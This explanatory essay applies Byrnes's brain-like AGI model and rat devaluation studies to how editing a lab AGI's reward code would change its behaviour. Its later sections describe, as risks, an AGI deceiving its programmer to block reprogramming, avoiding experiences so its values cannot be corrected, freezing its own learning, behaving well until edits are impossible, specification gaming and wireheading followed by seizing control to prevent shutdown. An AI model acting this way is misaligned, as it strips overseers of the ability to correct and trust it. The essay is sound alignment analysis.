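A hypothetical brain-like AGI runs a research laboratory. Its curiosity drive rewards new findings, and its helpfulness drive rewards several things, including each report the AGI files. It judges its plans using a separate value function for each drive. The table gives the likely effects of four edits, inferred from the rat, human and simulated cases.

| Edit | Habits | Learned worth of outcomes | Plans |
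|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the weight on curiosity | Weaken at once if the AGI stores their value separately for each drive, but otherwise persist | Each drive's value stays the same, but the combined value changes at once | Change at the next choice |
| Stop rewarding reports | Persist until practice without the reward weakens them | Stays high until the AGI experiences reports under the new code | Still aim at reports until their learned worth falls |
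| Start rewarding saved electricity | Stay the same | Starts at or near zero | Ignore the new reward until the AGI has experienced it |
| Make either change to the rewards with value learning switched off | Persist | Stays the same | Keep the old aims, though new facts can change the route |

**Lowering the weight on curiosity** changes the AGI's next plan, as in the example of the odd result and the report. But the AGI may still underestimate how much it will gain from being helpful, because it learned the value of starting a report when it often abandoned reports for something more interesting. Now that it is less easily distracted, starting a report should lead to more reward than the value it learned, and it will find this out only as it works.

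Raising a weight from zero might have no effect at first if the AGI had learned only about what it needed at the time, as animals do in one version of the reward basis model.

Byrnes expects habits to form when repetition moves value from an outcome to the action that leads to it. Someone who has often walked to a shelf for candy may set off without thinking of candy, because the walk itself has become appealing. If that appeal were stored as a separate value for each drive, changing a drive's weight would change the appeal too. Niv and colleagues' well-practiced rats didn't press more for sugar water when they became thirsty, so rats' habits don't seem to work this way. Designers might build an AGI whose habits do adjust to the new weight, unless those habits came from repetition alone and stored no value.

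**Ending the reward for reports** is harder, because the AGI has no weight for reports alone. Lowering the weight on helpfulness would also make it care less about everything else its supervisor wants. The programmers can set the reward for a report to 0, but the AGI's helpfulness value still reflects the reward that reports used to earn, so it would still plan to write them and might find better ways to write them.

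The thirst experiments suggest that the programmers could fix this by showing the AGI finished reports, so that the new reward function responds to them before the AGI has to write any. A planner should then value reports less and stop planning to write them, as the rats did with the solution after tasting it in a new state. A habit of writing a report every evening would have to be corrected separately, through repeated practice without the reward.

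The way programmers remove the reward could also matter. Byrnes thinks the brain's innate circuits sometimes let a learned prediction stand in for the signal it predicts. For example, a person who is afraid of spiders may feel terror just from thinking of one. The brain then gets no signal that garden spiders are harmless, so the fear can survive thousands of encounters. If an AGI worked this way, deleting the line of code that rewards reports might leave it relying on its old prediction that reports are good. Programmers would instead need code that explicitly returns 0 when a report arrives.

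Even an accurate correction might not spread far enough, just as rats' experience of water apparently didn't extend to strong sugar water. An AGI that learned printed reports were worthless might still value slide presentations. It might also treat the correction sessions as a separate situation, like the simulated agent that refused free pellets but kept pressing for them.

If someone edits the reward code to reward saving electricity, the AGI won't want to save electricity until it has received that reward. Byrnes argues that people can like or dislike only things they have a concept of, and an AGI that had never thought about its electricity use couldn't plan to reduce it. An AGI with the concept could read the new code and still be indifferent. To start wanting to save electricity, it would have to do so by chance or be guided into it.

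When the reward arrives, the AGI still has to work out what earned it. Byrnes's rule of thumb is that the thought in mind at that moment gets the credit, so a person who wins a prize may credit hard work or lucky underwear. If the AGI was talking to its supervisor when it switched off a machine, it might come to value the conversation. Once a mistaken idea predicts the reward well enough, little prediction error is left for learning the right one, as in the blocking experiments with animals.

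A new reward could change behavior faster if the code responded to a prediction the AGI already made, as Byrnes thinks the salt-starved rats' innate circuits did. In *Reward Function Design*, he gives the example of a spider that moves out of sight. Genes can supply a circuit that detects a spider in view, but not one that detects a spider behind the sofa. A learned predictor that feeds the reward function can cover both, so the thought of the hidden spider is unpleasant. If the AGI already had a reliable internal signal for "about to use less power", programmers could reward that signal, and plans to use less power might become attractive as soon as the AGI thought of them.

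Changing the reward for reports or electricity would have almost no effect if value learning were switched off. The AGI could collect the new rewards for years without changing what it wanted. Changing the weights would still work, because the AGI applies the rule that combines its values whenever it considers a plan. A reward that responded directly to its existing predictions would also work. The AGI would still learn facts, too. If it learned that nobody read its reports, it might stop writing them, but only if it valued them as a way to inform people.

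Programmers could instead edit the AGI's learned values directly. Byrnes has described a plan to find a concept such as human flourishing inside an AGI and make it a very strong desire, then limit later learning so that the desire can't fade or be outweighed. This would avoid the delay between changing the reward code and changing behavior, but the programmers would have to identify the right concept among everything the AGI had learned.

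### What the rats can and can't tell a designer

The most transferable part of these predictions is the arithmetic. A rat or a computer that stores only the total of several rewards can't separate out one that has since changed.

We can't learn from the rat experiments which parts a future AGI will store, because its designers will choose them. We also can't learn how much experience an AGI would need to change its behavior. A few tastes were enough to change what a rat did at a lever, but an AGI's plan could involve hundreds of steps, and its learning rate would be a setting in its code. Even the salt-starved rats, the closest animal parallel, only approached a lever rather than carrying out a long plan.

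Byrnes doesn't consider devaluation experiments one of the better ways to learn about the brain. He finds them too indirect because he can usually think of several explanations for a result, and he prefers studies that trace connections between neurons or stimulate or damage particular brain areas. The four predictions above rely partly on his explanations, so they would need revision if those explanations were wrong.

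An AGI might know that its reward code was about to be edited and might be able to prevent it, whereas the rats in these experiments did not know that the experimenters were about to change their needs and could not have stopped them.

### Resisting an edit

*The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of Byrnes's introduction to brain-like AGI that he revised in January 2026, describes an AGI that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer open her laptop. The AGI predicts that if it lets her reprogram it, it will stop working on cancer and a cure will become less likely, so it rejects that plan. It rates tricking her highly because it predicts that it could then go on looking for a cure. Almost any goal about the future gives an AGI a reason to protect that goal, even without a drive for self-preservation. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

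An AGI could resist an edit even if it had never been through one and had no more feelings about it than Byrnes has about cocaine. As one of his readers pointed out, a video game player who has never met an enemy still dodges its attack, because the player wants to win and can see that the attack would prevent that. Byrnes agreed that an AGI with goals about the future would want to take control of the weights. The same learned values that make an AGI slow to adopt a new reward could therefore lead it to fight the edit.

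An AGI could also resist an edit without doing anything obviously hostile. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. Smoking would probably be rewarding under his brain's reward function, so he makes sure his value function never learns that. He calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. If an edit can work only through experience, an AGI that wanted to keep its goals could avoid the experience. In the laboratory example, it might find reasons never to examine a finished report, or never to run the tests that would save electricity.

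An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which Byrnes describes as in effect editing the reward function to match the person's values. An AGI with access to its own code could preserve its goals by lowering its learning rate or building a successor that shares them. Continued learning can't be relied on to correct such plans, because the reward function responds after the plan has succeeded, when correction may be too late.

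For now, researchers who dislike what an agent is doing can switch it off, edit its reward and try again. When a simulated boat learned to score points by spinning in circles, they could change the rewards so that it had to follow the course to score. Byrnes expects this method to fail once an AI can plan around it, much as a person who thinks the cafeteria may be closed brings lunch. The AI might behave well until the programmers could no longer edit its reward.

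Byrnes considers resistance to goal changes a very strong default for an AGI, but not a certainty. A man in the middle of a long campaign for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is. But people welcome some changes in their desires and consider themselves older and wiser for them. An AGI could also have other preferences that outweighed its wish to keep its goals. Byrnes sketches an AGI that wants both to make paperclips and for people to remain in control. It scores each plan on both preferences and rejects a plan that makes more paperclips by taking control away from people. The second preference has to cover the whole course of the plan, because an AGI that cared only about the final result could seize control and hand it back later.

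The difficulty is giving the AGI that preference in time. Early in training, its values are close to random, but it isn't capable enough to interfere with its own learning. By the time it is capable enough, it must accept the process that changes its goals. Byrnes leaves out a third possibility, that even a very capable and motivated AGI can't interfere, because he considers it unrealistic.

### Learning the reward too well

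Programmers who get past this resistance may want the AGI to keep learning until its values match the new code. But code rarely captures exactly what they intended. If they punish the AGI for lying, the code can respond only to detected lies, so the AGI may learn to avoid getting caught. If they reward it when people give positive feedback, it may learn to force them to do so. Researchers call this specification gaming, and Byrnes argues that more learning makes it worse, because the AGI's values come to fit the reward function's flaws as well as its purpose.

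In the extreme case, the AGI learns that it can set its own reward signal directly. Byrnes calls this wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever for electrical stimulation of the brain until they collapsed from exhaustion. Such an AGI could be dangerous because it could foresee that people would shut it down and repair the fault, and might first try to take control of its surroundings to stop them.

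Switching off value learning at the right moment would prevent this, and Byrnes thinks doing so selectively could help. He suspects that people do something similar, and that the part of the brain that learns to recognize other people updates only when they are physically present. This would explain why people don't gradually learn to ignore the suffering of those who are out of sight, even though ignoring it would bring no immediate punishment. An AGI might likewise update certain values only in situations where its programmers trust the reward function.

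Programmers would then have to decide which values to freeze, and when. An AGI whose values were frozen too early would keep whatever desires it had at the time. Its ideas would still change as it learned about the world. Suppose it wanted to do what its supervisor wanted, and then discovered that people's wishes are often contradictory. A person could consult their feelings about each new case. An AGI with frozen values would have only its old concept of what its supervisor wanted, and Byrnes fears that it would extend that concept in ways that people found appalling.

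One commenter doubts that an AGI would be so helpless, because language models such as Claude already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral questions, using intuitions from their training. The commenter adds that much of human morality also comes from culture rather than instinct. Byrnes argues that strange cases in fiction are a poor test, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He expects powerful AI to create situations as unfamiliar to us as the modern world would be to an ancient Egyptian.
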